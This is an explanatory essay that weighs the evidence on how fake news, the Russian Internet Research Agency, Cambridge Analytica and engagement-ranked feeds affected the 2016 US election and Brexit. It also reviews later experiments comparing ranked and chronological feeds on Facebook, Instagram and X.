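Two votes in 2016 turned the influence of social media into a political issue. On 23 June Britain voted to leave the European Union, and on 8 November Donald Trump won the American presidency despite losing the national popular vote to Hillary Clinton. People looking for an explanation blamed invented news stories on Facebook, a covert Russian propaganda campaign, and Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. Different people ran each operation and the material reached voters by different routes, though public debate often treats them as one scandal.

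### Invented stories for advertising money

Many of the false stories came from Veles, a small town in Macedonia. PRI (2016) reported that it was home to at least 100 fake news sites about American politics, most of them pro-Trump. Each click earned the site's owner a fraction of a penny from advertising. According to the University of Haifa's *The Recipe for Fake News* (2020), the average site made about $1,200, apparently per month, when the average monthly salary in Macedonia was around $400. At half a cent per click, making $1,200 would take 240,000 clicks.

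The operators began by publishing false stories about both candidates. Attacks on Trump drew few likes and shares, while stories that supported him or attacked Clinton drew many, so the operators favoured those. This is one of the clearest examples of engagement changing what people produce. It doesn't show how much Facebook's ranking contributed to the change, because likes and shares also reflect what American readers enjoyed, and the operators could have seen the same pattern with a chronological feed.

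Later investigations found more organisation than early reports, which described the operators as teenagers who had stumbled on an easy way to make money. OCCRP's *The Secret Players Behind Macedonia's Fake News Sites* reports that a Macedonian media lawyer, Trajche Arsov, launched the town's political news industry and worked closely with two American partners for at least six months around the election. Hughes and Waismel-Manor's *The Macedonian Fake News Industry and the 2016 US Election* traces the business to Mirko Ceselkoski, who taught himself and trained others in it. Some producers told CNN that they had also paid Facebook for advertisements.

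False stories also came from outside Veles. A 24-year-old Romanian ran Ending the Fed, a site registered in March 2016 that published four of the ten most popular false stories. He said his main aim was to help Trump. Paul Horner, an American, wrote pro-Trump hoaxes for money but claimed to oppose Trump.

A week after the election, BuzzFeed News published figures that shaped much of the later debate. Between August and election day, the 20 most successful false election stories drew 8.7 million shares, reactions and comments on Facebook, compared with 7.4 million for the 20 most successful election stories from 19 major news sites.

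These figures compare only each group's most successful stories. A newspaper whose readers are spread over hundreds of articles can have a far larger total audience than a hoax site and still score lower in this comparison. The major outlets had been well ahead earlier in the year, when one *Huffington Post* blog post about Trump drew 2.2 million interactions. The result also depends on the definition of fake news. BuzzFeed News included false stories from highly partisan sites as well as pure hoaxes, and *The scale of Facebook's problem depends upon how 'fake news' is classified* (Rogers, 2020) shows that a stricter definition makes the problem look smaller.

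Facebook's software promoted at least one such story directly. In August 2016 its "Trending" box, which listed popular topics beside the feed, featured Ending the Fed's false report that Fox News had fired the presenter Megyn Kelly. The News Feed also ranked posts by predicted engagement, so it probably gave extra exposure to stories that people shared so readily. But no published study compares these stories' reach in the ranked feed with the reach they would have had in a chronological one, so the size of the amplification is unknown.

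### Many shares, few stories per person

Allcott and Gentzkow (2017), in *Social Media and Fake News in the 2016 Election*, compiled 156 false election stories that fact-checkers and BuzzFeed News had identified in the three months before the vote. Facebook users had shared the 115 pro-Trump stories about 30 million times and the 41 pro-Clinton stories about 8 million times.

The stories were shared 38 million times, only about once for every six or seven of the 248 million adults in the United States. To estimate how often the stories were read, Allcott and Gentzkow looked for figures on how many page visits a share produces. The highest they found was 14, and they used 20 as a generous upper limit. That gives 760 million visits, or about three per adult over the whole period.

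They also checked this estimate against web traffic data, which showed 159 million visits to 65 fake news sites in the month around the election, or 0.64 per adult. Only about 55 per cent of a sample of articles on those sites were false, which implies about 0.35 visits per adult to false articles. The top news sites received 3 billion visits in the same month.

The other check was a survey of 1,208 people after the election. About 15 per cent remembered seeing a typical false headline that had really circulated. But about 14 per cent also remembered headlines that the researchers had made up for the survey, so most of these "memories" were probably mistaken. The difference, before rounding, was 1.2 percentage points. The average real headline in the survey had 0.386 million shares, so the number of false stories that an average adult saw and remembered was roughly

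(0.012 ÷ 0.386) × 38 ≈ 1.2

Allcott and Gentzkow give 1.14 because they rounded partway through. Their data rule out a difference above 2.9 points, and a difference of that size would raise the estimate to about 2.9 stories. The calculation assumes that memories rise in proportion to shares, and it leaves out stories that influenced people who later forgot them. None of the three methods fully counts people who scrolled past a false headline without clicking.

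*Exposure to untrustworthy websites in the 2016 U.S. election* (Guess, Nyhan and Reifler, 2020) tracked web browsing on the computers of 2,525 Americans, with their consent, from 7 October to 14 November 2016. It counted visits to 490 sites that researchers had rated as untrustworthy. About 44 per cent of Americans visited at least one. On average, these sites supplied 5.9 per cent of the articles people read on hard news and untrustworthy sites combined.

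The fifth of people with the most conservative reading habits made 62 per cent of all visits to untrustworthy sites. The most conservative tenth read an average of 91 articles from untrustworthy conservative sites, and the next tenth read an average of 25. Among Trump's supporters, 57 per cent read at least one article from an untrustworthy conservative site, compared with 28 per cent of Clinton's.

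*Exposure to untrustworthy websites in the 2020 US election* (Moore, Dahlke and Hancock, 2023) reports that people in the 2016 study who visited any untrustworthy site averaged 32 visits each. That is about 14 visits per adult across the whole population in less than six weeks, more than twenty times Allcott and Gentzkow's traffic figure. The common summary that the average American saw only one or a few false stories should therefore be treated with some care.

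Much of the gap probably comes from the different lists of sites. The longer list included sites that mixed false stories with partisan but accurate ones, so a visit to one didn't necessarily involve reading anything false. An earlier analysis, cited by Grinberg and colleagues, estimated that 27 per cent of people visited a fake news site and that such sites accounted for 2.6 per cent of hard news visits. In all these estimates, most news reading took place on other sites, but they don't support a single precise figure for how much false news people saw.

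### A few accounts with most of the exposure

Exposure to fake news was even more concentrated on Twitter. *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election* (Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues, 2019) matched 16,442 accounts to voter registration records and examined political links from August to early December 2016. Sources that the researchers classed as fake news supplied 5 per cent of all the political links in these users' feeds. One per cent of the users accounted for 80 per cent of that exposure, and 0.1 per cent, or about 16 accounts, posted nearly 80 per cent of the links to such sources.

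An average can hide this kind of distribution. Suppose that 1,000 users receive 100,000 fake news links, an average of 100 each. If ten users account for 80 per cent of the links, they receive 8,000 each, while the other 990 receive about 20 each. It would then be accurate to report 100,000 exposures and also to say that hardly anyone saw much fake news.

Grinberg and colleagues excluded the most extreme accounts and estimated that the remaining users each received 204 such links in the last month of the campaign. If users saw about 5 per cent of the posts from accounts they followed, each would have seen about ten of these links.

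The heaviest sharers tweeted a median of 71 times a day, while the median user tweeted once every ten days. The researchers suspect many heavy sharers used software to post automatically. In a simulation, limiting each account to 20 political links a day removed 32 per cent of fake news content while affecting only 1 per cent of what ordinary users posted. A platform could impose such a limit without judging whether any story was true.

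These results also complicate the finding by Vosoughi and colleagues that people were more likely to retweet false stories than true ones. Twitter users in the 2016 sample who received a link that suited their politics were about equally likely to share it whether or not it came from a fake news source. However, Vosoughi and colleagues compared individual stories that fact-checkers had judged, while the study of the 2016 sample compared outlets.

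The concentration on Twitter provides little evidence about its ranking system. Grinberg and colleagues used the posts of the accounts each user followed to work out what could have appeared in that user's feed, but they did not observe which posts Twitter placed at the top.

### How people reached untrustworthy sites

Browsing records give better, though indirect, evidence about Facebook's role. Guess and colleagues checked whether Facebook, Google, Twitter or a webmail service was among the last three pages a person had opened in the 30 seconds before each article.

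| Page visited shortly before | Articles on untrustworthy sites | Articles on hard news sites |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 15.1% | 5.9% |
| Webmail | 9.5% | 5.4% |
| Google | 3.3% | 6.2% |
| Twitter | 1.0% | 1.5% |

During the 2016 US presidential election, readers were more than two and a half times as likely to have visited Facebook before an untrustworthy article as before a hard news article. In the University of Exeter's *Facebook “prominent gateway” to untrustworthy websites during 2016 US presidential election*, researcher Jason Reifler suggests that Facebook's size may explain its importance. Size alone can't explain this difference, since a large site should send more readers to both kinds of article.

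Ranking might explain the difference, but so might the habits of the people who shared these stories. Visits to untrustworthy articles also followed email use disproportionately often, although inboxes did not rank messages by how much outrage they would provoke. Readers may have subscribed to the sites' newsletters or received links from like-minded friends. Similarly, on Facebook they may have followed the sites' pages or seen links from friends.

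Heavy Facebook users were more likely to visit untrustworthy conservative sites. Among Clinton's supporters, 17 per cent of the lightest Facebook users visited one, compared with 46 per cent of the heaviest. Among Trump's supporters, the figures were 40 and 74 per cent. Heavy Facebook users may spend more time online in general, so this comparison doesn't show that Facebook caused the visits.

Whatever Facebook's role was in 2016, it had shrunk by the 2020 presidential election. Moore and colleagues used a similar method that year, but their list of sites was more than three times as long and they included phones. The share of Americans who visited an untrustworthy site had fallen from 44 to 26 per cent, and the share of such visits that came shortly after a visit to Facebook from 15.1 to 5.6 per cent. This fits the decline in engagement on Facebook that Allcott and colleagues found after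 2016, though other things besides Facebook's own measures also changed over those four years.

### Did false stories change votes?

The best-known evidence that false stories changed votes comes from a survey by Richard Gunther, Paul Beck and Erik Nisbet of people who said they had voted for Barack Obama in 2012. Those who believed false stories about Clinton were less likely to say they had voted for her in 2016. But the survey took place after the election, so people who had already turned against Clinton may have been more willing to believe that she was gravely ill, and some may have first heard the claim from the interviewer.

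Guess and colleagues had better data, including voting intentions from before the election and official records of who voted. They found no clear relationship between visiting untrustworthy conservative sites and either supporting Trump or voting. But their estimates were so imprecise that the researchers could rule out only very large effects, of about 10 percentage points on support for Trump and 9 on turnout. The study would probably have missed an effect a tenth of that size, which would still have been politically important.

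A comparison with television advertising suggests a smaller effect. Guess and colleagues cite an estimate that between one and three of every 10,000 people who see an additional television advertisement switch to the candidate it supports. If false stories were equally persuasive and the average adult remembered 1.14 of them, they would have changed the votes of at most about 0.03 per cent of adults, which is less than Trump's margin in any of the decisive states. But an invented report that the Pope has endorsed a candidate may persuade people more than an advertisement because they don't expect it to be propaganda, or less because most readers of these stories already supported the candidate.

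### The Russian campaign

The Internet Research Agency (IRA) was a company in St Petersburg, closely linked to the Russian government, whose employees posed as Americans online. Some of its Facebook pages supported Black activism, while others supported gun rights, Texan independence or the police. In May 2016 it used two pages to organise opposing demonstrations outside an Islamic centre in Houston, and real people came to both.

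In 2017 Facebook told Congress that IRA pages had published about 80,000 posts over roughly two years. About 29 million people had received these posts directly in their feeds, and as many as 126 million could have received them either directly or through other users' likes, shares and comments. The company said the posts made up about one in 23,000 items in Americans' feeds. At that rate, someone who scrolled past 200 items a day would see one about every four months.

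These figures are compatible for the same reason the share counts are. The 126 million includes anyone who might have scrolled past a single post in two years, and it doesn't measure how much attention they paid. One in 23,000 items is an average, so it doesn't show that some people followed several IRA pages and saw their posts every day.

Facebook also sold the IRA more than 3,000 advertisements for about $100,000. It estimated that about 11 million people saw at least one. More than half of the views came after the election, and about a quarter of the advertisements reached nobody. Facebook explained that some advertisements lose every auction because the system predicts that they won't interest anyone. So the delivery system filtered out some of the IRA's advertisements, although it would also have favoured any that users seemed likely to click.

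In a report published in October 2019 with support from both parties, the US Senate's intelligence committee concluded that the IRA had tried to harm Clinton's chances and help Trump at the Kremlin's direction, and that it had targeted Black Americans more than any other group. The committee also found that the operation relied much more on ordinary posts than on paid advertisements. This makes ranking and resharing more relevant than the advertising system. The findings do not show that the IRA changed the result, and American intelligence agencies had said in January 2017 that they did not assess that question.

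Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) looked for effects of the Russian campaign in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*. They surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users several times during 2016 and collected the tweets posted to their timelines. They estimated that the campaign had potentially reached 32 million Americans on Twitter, based on the share of respondents who could have seen at least one of its tweets.

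Exposure to Russian tweets was again highly concentrated, with 1 per cent of users accounting for 70 per cent of it and 10 per cent accounting for 98 per cent. People who called themselves strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian tweets in their timelines as Democrats or independents did. In the last month of the campaign, the average user's timeline contained about 4 Russian tweets a day, while the median user's contained none. The average timeline also contained 106 tweets a day from national news media and 35 from American politicians.

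Most users had not chosen to follow the Russian accounts. By election day, 75 to 80 per cent of the exposure came through other people's retweets, so ordinary Americans were spreading much of the IRA's material without knowing its source. Like Grinberg and colleagues, the researchers recorded tweets that could have appeared in a timeline. They therefore can't tell whether Twitter's ranked timeline, new that year, promoted or demoted the Russian tweets.

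Eady and colleagues then compared each person's views at the start of the campaign with their views just before the election. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in people's opinions on eight issues, such as the proposed wall on the Mexican border, or changes in how far apart they thought the candidates were. For all but one of the 18 outcomes, the data rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations. That would be 6 points on a 100-point scale where answers have a standard deviation of 30, so the study rules out large shifts more firmly than small ones.

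To estimate the effect on voting, the researchers compared the observed level of exposure with a hypothetical level of zero. Their central estimate was that exposure changed Trump's vote by −0.18 percentage points, with a 90 per cent interval from −1.15 to +0.78. They compared this with Trump's margin of 0.77 points in Wisconsin. His margin in Michigan was smaller, but Clinton's easiest route to victory required her to win both states and Pennsylvania.

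The comparison with Wisconsin needs two adjustments. A voter who switches from Clinton to Trump changes the margin by two votes, so a shift of 0.78 points would change it by 1.56 points. But only about 21 per cent of adults used Twitter. If they voted at the same rate as everyone else, the overall margin would change by about 0.33 points. That is enough to decide Michigan, where Trump won by about 0.2 points, but not Wisconsin.

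This makes it unlikely that the Twitter campaign decided the election by itself. But the researchers did not assign exposure at random, and they stress that they can't be confident the relationships are causal. They also studied only Twitter, while the IRA was active on Facebook and Instagram too. The most exposed users were strong Republicans, so the results provide little evidence of how the same posts would have affected undecided voters or Black Democrats.

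The IRA's known advertising in the Brexit campaign was negligible. Facebook told Britain's Electoral Commission that the IRA had spent 97 cents on three relevant advertisements, seen about 200 times. Those figures leave out unpaid posts and other Russian organisations. In 2020 Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee complained that the government had not tried to find out whether Russia had interfered in the referendum, so the lack of evidence is partly due to the lack of a proper investigation.

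### How Cambridge Analytica got its data

Cambridge Analytica was a political consultancy set up by the British company SCL Group. In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, agreed to supply it with data through his own company. About 270,000 people installed his app and answered a personality questionnaire, many of them for a small payment. At the time, Facebook also let apps collect information about users' friends, including the pages they had "liked". This gave Kogan data on up to 87 million people.

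The personality questionnaire measured the "big five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Kogan used the app users' answers to find which likes went with which traits, then predicted the traits of friends who had never taken the test. Cambridge Analytica wanted these predictions matched to American voter records. In theory, a campaign could then show anxious voters an advertisement about burglars and show traditional voters one about fathers teaching their sons to hunt.

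Facebook learned of the transfer from a newspaper report in 2015 and asked the companies to delete the data, but did not tell the people affected. The story became a scandal in March 2018, when Christopher Wylie, a former Cambridge Analytica employee, described the project to the press. Cambridge Analytica closed that May. The US Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook $5 billion for privacy violations in 2019, and in October 2026 a New Mexico judge ordered its parent company to pay $25 billion in a consumer protection case that arose from the affair.

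### Did psychological targeting work?

Alexander Nix, Cambridge Analytica's chief executive, said in 2016 that the company could predict the personality of every adult in the United States. He had a commercial interest in making the claim, and the company's critics had their own reasons to accept it without question.

Matching advertisements to people's personalities has some scientific support. Sandra Matz and colleagues (2017) showed more than 3 million people Facebook advertisements for beauty products and apps, with versions written for different personalities. Advertisements that matched people's predicted personality drew up to 40 per cent more clicks and up to 50 per cent more purchases. But purchases were very rare, so even the largest increase meant few extra sales. Dean Eckles and colleagues pointed out in reply that Facebook's delivery system had chosen which members of the target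 audience saw each advertisement. The people who saw the matching versions may have been more likely to buy anyway.

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), fined Facebook £500,000 in 2018 for failing to protect users' data, the most the law then allowed. Facebook later agreed to pay without admitting liability. The ICO also seized Cambridge Analytica's computers. The information commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, reported the final results of the investigation to Parliament in October 2020.

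The ICO found that Cambridge Analytica had mostly used widely available methods and had apparently exaggerated when it claimed to hold more than 5,000 pieces of data on each of 230 million Americans. Its models had some success with people whose data had been used to build them, but were probably much less accurate for anyone else. Some of the company's staff doubted that its methods worked as advertised.

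The ICO's findings weaken the claim that Cambridge Analytica had an unusually powerful tool, though the ICO did not measure the effect of any advertisement on American voters. The company's conduct was still harmful because millions of people lost control of their personal information without agreeing to it, whether or not anyone used it to change a vote.

The ICO also found that the company had not been involved in the Brexit referendum beyond some early enquiries about data held by the UK Independence Party. Vote Leave, the official campaign for Brexit, gave most of its digital advertising to AggregateIQ, a Canadian firm that had also worked for SCL. Dominic Cummings, who ran Vote Leave, said the campaign served about a billion targeted advertisements, mostly near the end. The Electoral Commission fined Vote Leave £61,000 for breaking spending rules, partly because of money another group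 had spent with AggregateIQ. The ruling doesn't establish how many people the advertisements persuaded.

### The Trump campaign's ordinary advertising

Trump's campaign hired Cambridge Analytica in 2016, but the campaign's digital director, Brad Parscale, later said he hadn't used psychological targeting and didn't think it worked. He credited Facebook's standard advertising tools, which any business could buy. Parscale had an interest in saying this, since it left more of the credit for his own team.

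In rough outline, the campaign's usual method was to upload a list of known supporters so that Facebook could find other users who resembled them. The campaign then told Facebook what measurable result it wanted, such as a donation or an email address, and supplied many versions of each advertisement with different pictures, wording or buttons. Facebook's delivery system predicted who was most likely to respond, and the campaign put more money into the versions that did best.

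According to an internal Facebook paper that Bloomberg reported in 2018, Trump's campaign spent $44 million on Facebook between June and November 2016, and Clinton's spent $28 million. Trump's campaign ran 5.9 million versions of its advertisements, compared with 66,000 for Clinton's. It also spent 84 per cent of its budget on asking people to do something, such as donate, compared with 56 per cent for Clinton's. Facebook employees worked alongside Parscale's team. The company offered the same arrangement to Clinton's campaign, which declined it.

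This system suits fundraising particularly well. If a campaign spends $10,000 on an advertisement and raises $15,000 from it, it can run the advertisement again and still have $5,000 for television or travel. Facebook's optimisation could therefore have helped Trump even if no advertisement changed anyone's opinion of him.

Some people suspected that Trump's provocative style also earned him cheaper advertising, since the auction favours advertisements that people are likely to respond to. In 2018 Facebook published the two campaigns' average prices, which showed that Trump's campaign paid slightly more per view on most days. This rules out a large overall discount. But the campaigns were buying different audiences and asking for different results, so the comparison doesn't show that the auction treated them alike. The experiments by Ali and colleagues held those things constant and found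 that a candidate paid more to reach the other side's supporters.

Andrew Bosworth, who ran Facebook's advertising business in 2016, later wrote in an internal memo that Trump won because he ran "the single best digital ad campaign I've ever seen from any advertiser". He dismissed Russia, misinformation and Cambridge Analytica as explanations. Bosworth was well placed to judge the campaign's quality, but he did not estimate how many votes it won, and his role may have inclined him to overrate the influence of Facebook's advertising.

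Trump's 2016 campaign may also have tried to discourage some people from voting. In 2020 Channel 4 News obtained a campaign database that placed 3.5 million Black Americans in a category called "Deterrence". Black turnout fell from about 67 per cent in 2012 to 60 per cent in 2016, but Obama was no longer on the ballot, and the database doesn't show which advertisements people in that category saw or whether they voted.

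### What the evidence can say about the results

Trump won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin by about 78,000 votes in total, out of nearly 14 million. Clinton would have become president if about 39,000 voters (fewer than three in every thousand), in the right proportions across the three states, had switched from Trump to her.

Hardly any study of persuasion can detect an effect as small as 0.3 percentage points. Doing so would require an enormous sample, because chance differences between groups of a few thousand people are much larger. A finding of no effect on votes in 2016 therefore means that any effect was too small for the study to detect. The browsing study by Guess and colleagues would have missed an effect thirty times as large as one that could have changed the result.

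In an election this close, almost anything that moved a few voters could have been decisive, including the weather, a candidate's travel schedule or the FBI director's announcement about Clinton's emails eleven days before the vote. Showing that false stories could have changed the result therefore would not show that they were its main cause. An accurate total would also have to subtract influences that worked against Trump, such as the 8 million shares of pro-Clinton falsehoods.

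Kathleen Hall Jamieson, a scholar of political communication, makes the most detailed argument that Russia probably tipped the election. In *Cyberwar* (2018), she relies less on the IRA's posts than on emails that Russian military intelligence stole from Democrats, which newspapers and television covered heavily in the final weeks of the campaign. Because her argument is largely about hacking and the news media, it could be correct even if engagement-based ranking had no effect on anyone's vote, and studies of social media posts can't refute it.

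*A note on internet use and the 2016 U.S. presidential election outcome* (Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2018) used election surveys from 1996 to 2016 to compare internet users with non-users. Relative to earlier Republican results, Trump did at least as well among the people who used the internet least as among those who used it more. If social media had been the main reason for his support, he should have gained most among the people who used the internet most.

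This is good evidence against the broadest claims about social media and Trump's rise. It doesn't rule out a small effect in three states, because a general swing towards Trump among older, less connected voters could easily hide a shift of a few tenths of a percentage point among everyone else. People who never went online could also have heard false stories from friends or from television programmes that repeated them.

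It is harder to argue that targeted advertising or false stories online decided the Brexit referendum. Leave won by about 1.27 million votes, so nearly 2 per cent of voters would have had to switch sides to change the result, about seven times the share needed in the three American states. No study has shown an effect of that size on the referendum.

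## Whether ranking changes political opinions

A ranking system could change someone's exposure (which posts they see), perception (what they think other people are like), opinions about policies, politicians or parties, and political behaviour, such as voting or donating. A man who sees more angry posts about immigration may decide that the country is angrier than he thought without changing his own view of immigration. Or he may change that view and still vote as before. In the Bluesky experiment by Brady and colleagues, the engagement feed changed how hostile people thought their network was, but had no detectable effect on what they posted.

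Effects on individuals over a few weeks can also differ from effects on a society where nearly everyone, including journalists and politicians, has used ranked feeds for years.

### Chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram

The largest experiments took place around the 2020 American election, when Meta worked with outside academics led by Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker. Meta placed invitations at the top of people's feeds in August 2020, and more than 20,000 users of each platform joined the test of chronological feeds. From 24 September to 23 December, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues showed a randomly chosen group the newest posts first and left the others with the usual ranking. Participants answered surveys before and after the election and shared data on their activity on the platforms.

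The chronological feed substantially changed what people saw on Facebook. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, reports that the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two thirds, while the share of uncivil content fell by almost half. The share from like-minded sources fell from 53.7 to 48.1 per cent, and the share from sources on the other political side fell from 20.7 to 18.7 per cent. People saw more content from moderate friends and from sources with mixed audiences, according to UT Austin News' *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* (2023), and more political content overall. They also spent less time on Facebook and Instagram and more on TikTok and YouTube.

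The researchers found no significant difference in participants' affective polarisation, issue polarisation (how closely people's opinions line up with their party's), knowledge of the election or likelihood of saying they had voted. Stroud and Tucker concluded that changing the algorithm for a few months is unlikely to change political attitudes, but said they did not know why. The change may have been too short, or may have come too late for people who had used the platforms for years.

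Posts with links to political news also made up only 3.9 per cent of the content that American adults saw on Facebook between September 2020 and February 2021. At that rate, someone who scrolls past 200 items a day would see about eight such posts, and could also learn about politics from television, conversation and other websites. The treatment did not completely remove the influence of ranking, because participants' friends still had ranked feeds and shared what they found there.

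Meta could not block the results, and the academics had the final say over the analysis. But Michael Wagner, an academic who observed the project as its independent rapporteur, concluded that Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the researchers' independence. He also called the studies rigorous and carefully checked, so his criticism is more about the choice of research questions than the accuracy of the findings.

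### Like-minded sources and political advertisements

The same project tested whether Facebook makes people more partisan by surrounding them with others who agree. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), studied 23,377 users over the same three months. For a randomly chosen group, they reduced by about a third the content from friends, groups and pages that shared the user's politics. They found no measurable effect on eight political attitudes they had listed in advance, including affective polarisation and ideological extremity.

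Most of the content that replaced posts from like-minded sources came from sources with no strong leaning either way, so the experiment didn't test what happens when people hear much more from their opponents. Complete echo chambers were also fairly uncommon, with about a fifth of Facebook users getting more than 75 per cent of what they saw from like-minded sources.

*The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, by Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, describes another experiment, with 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. For the six weeks before the election, the researchers replaced all the political ads in some participants' feeds with other ads. For another group on Facebook, they removed only the ads that campaigns had targeted using their own data, such as lists of supporters.

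Removing the ads had no detectable effect on political knowledge, polarisation, trust in the election, participation, views of Donald Trump, turnout or votes. The estimates rule out effects on polarisation larger than 0.043 standard deviations, which is about how much American polarisation has grown every two years, on average, since 1978. They also rule out effects larger than almost certainly 0.69 percentage points on turnout and 2.7 on Trump's margin over Joe Biden. The paper gives these limits as 0.0069 and 0.027 "percentage points", but both variables count a whole vote as 1. Biden won Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin by less than one point each, so an effect too small for this study to detect could still have mattered.

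The ads had little chance of converting anyone, because the campaigns and the delivery system sent presidential ads mostly to each party's own supporters. Of the presidential ads that Facebook users in the control group saw, 46 per cent asked for donations and only 26 per cent tried to persuade. People who said they were undecided saw fewer political ads than people who had made up their minds. The result therefore applies to political advertising as campaigns used it in the last weeks of a heavily covered election. Allcott and colleagues note that ads may have larger effects earlier in a campaign or in less polarised contests.

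### Facebook's emergency measures

Facebook feared unrest over the election result and introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" changes during these experiments, so its ranking was not in its usual state. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, objected that the changes altered the control group's feed midway through the chronological-feed experiment, and that the paper on that experiment did not report them. Readers could wrongly conclude that Facebook's everyday ranking protects people from misinformation.

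Details of only twelve of Meta's "break glass" measures are public, and they come from a leaked congressional memo. Jackson, who helped to write the memo, explains one called proportional demotion in *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (2024). If Facebook's software rated a post 30 per cent likely to be hate speech or incitement, it cut the post's distribution by 30 per cent. Facebook also demoted posts containing phrases linked to claims of voter fraud, and posts from publishers with low scores for news quality.

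Bagchi and colleagues used separate Facebook data on more than a thousand news sources to estimate the measures' effect. From election day to 8 March 2021, untrustworthy sources' share of news views was about 24 per cent lower than in the surrounding months. In the original experiment, the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9 per cent lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one.

By a rough calculation, the measures might explain between about a fifth and a half of that gap. Suppose that untrustworthy sources supply 100 items in the chronological feed, and so about 59 in the ranked feed. If the measures cut the ranked figure by 24 per cent throughout the 91-day experiment, it would have been about 78 without them. If the cut applied only from election day, 40 days in, the figure would have been about 68. In both cases, the ranked feed would still have contained fewer items from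 untrustworthy sources than the chronological one.

The true figure could lie outside this range. The two studies defined untrustworthy sources differently, and Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge that a surge in election falsehoods may have affected their estimate. According to Jackson, Facebook also withdrew some measures well before the experiment ended, including the one on claims of voter fraud, which lapsed on 30 November and returned after the 6 January attack on the Capitol.

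The objection applies to opinions as well as exposure. If the emergency measures made the ranked feed calmer than usual, finding no difference between it and a chronological feed would be weaker evidence about ordinary ranking. In the experiment on like-minded sources, which ran on the same dates, the researchers measured all the survey outcomes after the election, when at least some of the emergency measures were in force.

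Jackson reports that the researchers stood by their methods and results, and pointed out that they had warned against the simpler conclusions Meta drew. They had also written in their paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results. This is a reasonable defence of the experiment, since random assignment made it a fair comparison of the two feeds people had at the time, but it does not answer the complaint about generalising to other times. *Science*, which had published the study, ran an editorial saying that the emergency measures may have influenced the paper's conclusions, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

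### Turning X's algorithm on and off

All the Meta experiments took something away from people who already had a ranked feed. Gauthier and colleagues also tested the effect of giving a ranked feed to people who had been using a chronological one. They did this on X, without the company's help. In 2023 X let people choose between a ranked "For You" feed and a chronological "Following" feed. The researchers recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov, randomly assigned each to one of the two feeds, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks that summer. In all, 4,965 people finished the study.

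Before the study, 76 per cent of participants used the ranked feed, which was the default, and 24 per cent used the chronological one. The researchers treated the 3,759 people who began on the ranked feed and the 1,206 who began on the chronological feed as separate experiments. In each, they compared people who switched to the other feed with people who kept the one they had. The table gives the differences in percentage points.

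| Outcome | Switching on | Switching off |
|---|---|---|
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Share of policy priorities that Republicans stress | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Thinks the criminal investigations of Trump are unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Does not view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively | +7.4 | −0.8 |

All four effects of switching on are statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching off is. The Republican priorities included inflation, immigration and crime. Scores on this question are mostly multiples of one third, which suggests each person had three priorities. An average rise of 4.7 points is equivalent to about one person in seven swapping one of their three priorities for a Republican one.

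People who switched to the ranked feed took more conservative positions on some current issues, but their party loyalty and feelings about the two parties did not change. The shift seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed, but the sample was too small to test this difference reliably.

The positive results come from the smaller group, so the size of the effects is uncertain. The 95 per cent interval for policy priorities runs from 0.7 to 8.7 points, so the shift could be negligible or large. The researchers also tested several outcomes, which raises the chance of a false positive. To guard against this, they combined all the questions on policy and current events into one index. This index moved in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations among those who switched on, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.21.

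The lack of an effect from turning the algorithm off is harder to attribute to chance, because that group was three times as large. If turning it on and turning it off had equal and opposite effects, turning it off would have lowered the score for Republican priorities by 4.7 points. The published figures imply an interval of about −1.2 to +3.1 points for the effect of turning it off, which excludes a fall of that size.

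Several hundred participants ran a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. The feeds differed clearly in their politics and even more in the kinds of account that appeared.

| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| From news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
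| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

People who switched to the ranked feed saw more conservative posts and more posts by activists, but less than half as many from news organisations. The experiment can't show which of these changes affected their opinions. Reading less news coverage of the war in Ukraine could matter as much as reading more posts by people who oppose helping Ukraine.

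### Why switching off may not undo switching on

Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the algorithm has lasting effects because it shows people accounts that they then follow. Those accounts' posts still appear if users later switch to a chronological feed, so turning ranking off removes only part of what ranking added.

The researchers could see which accounts 2,387 of the participants followed. Among those who began on the chronological feed, 11.7 per cent of the people who switched to the ranked feed followed at least one conservative account by the end, compared with 8.0 per cent of those who did not switch. The difference was mainly in follows of conservative activists, and there was no similar rise for liberal accounts or news outlets. Among people who began on the ranked feed, switching to the chronological feed made no significant difference to the kinds of account they followed.

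The researchers also checked what people would see if they used the chronological feed after the experiment. The share of posts from conservative accounts in that feed was 9 percentage points higher for people who had switched the algorithm on than for those who had not. This is good evidence that a few weeks of ranking can alter a chronological feed.

It is less certain that following conservative accounts changed people's opinions. Only about 4 people in 100 started following a conservative account because of the switch, while about 7 in 100 stopped viewing Zelensky positively. Most of the change in opinion may therefore have come directly from posts in the ranked feed. People can also keep an opinion without being reminded of it, such as a low opinion of a politician they no longer read about. Nobody moved the newly exposed users back to a chronological feed to see whether their opinions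 changed back.

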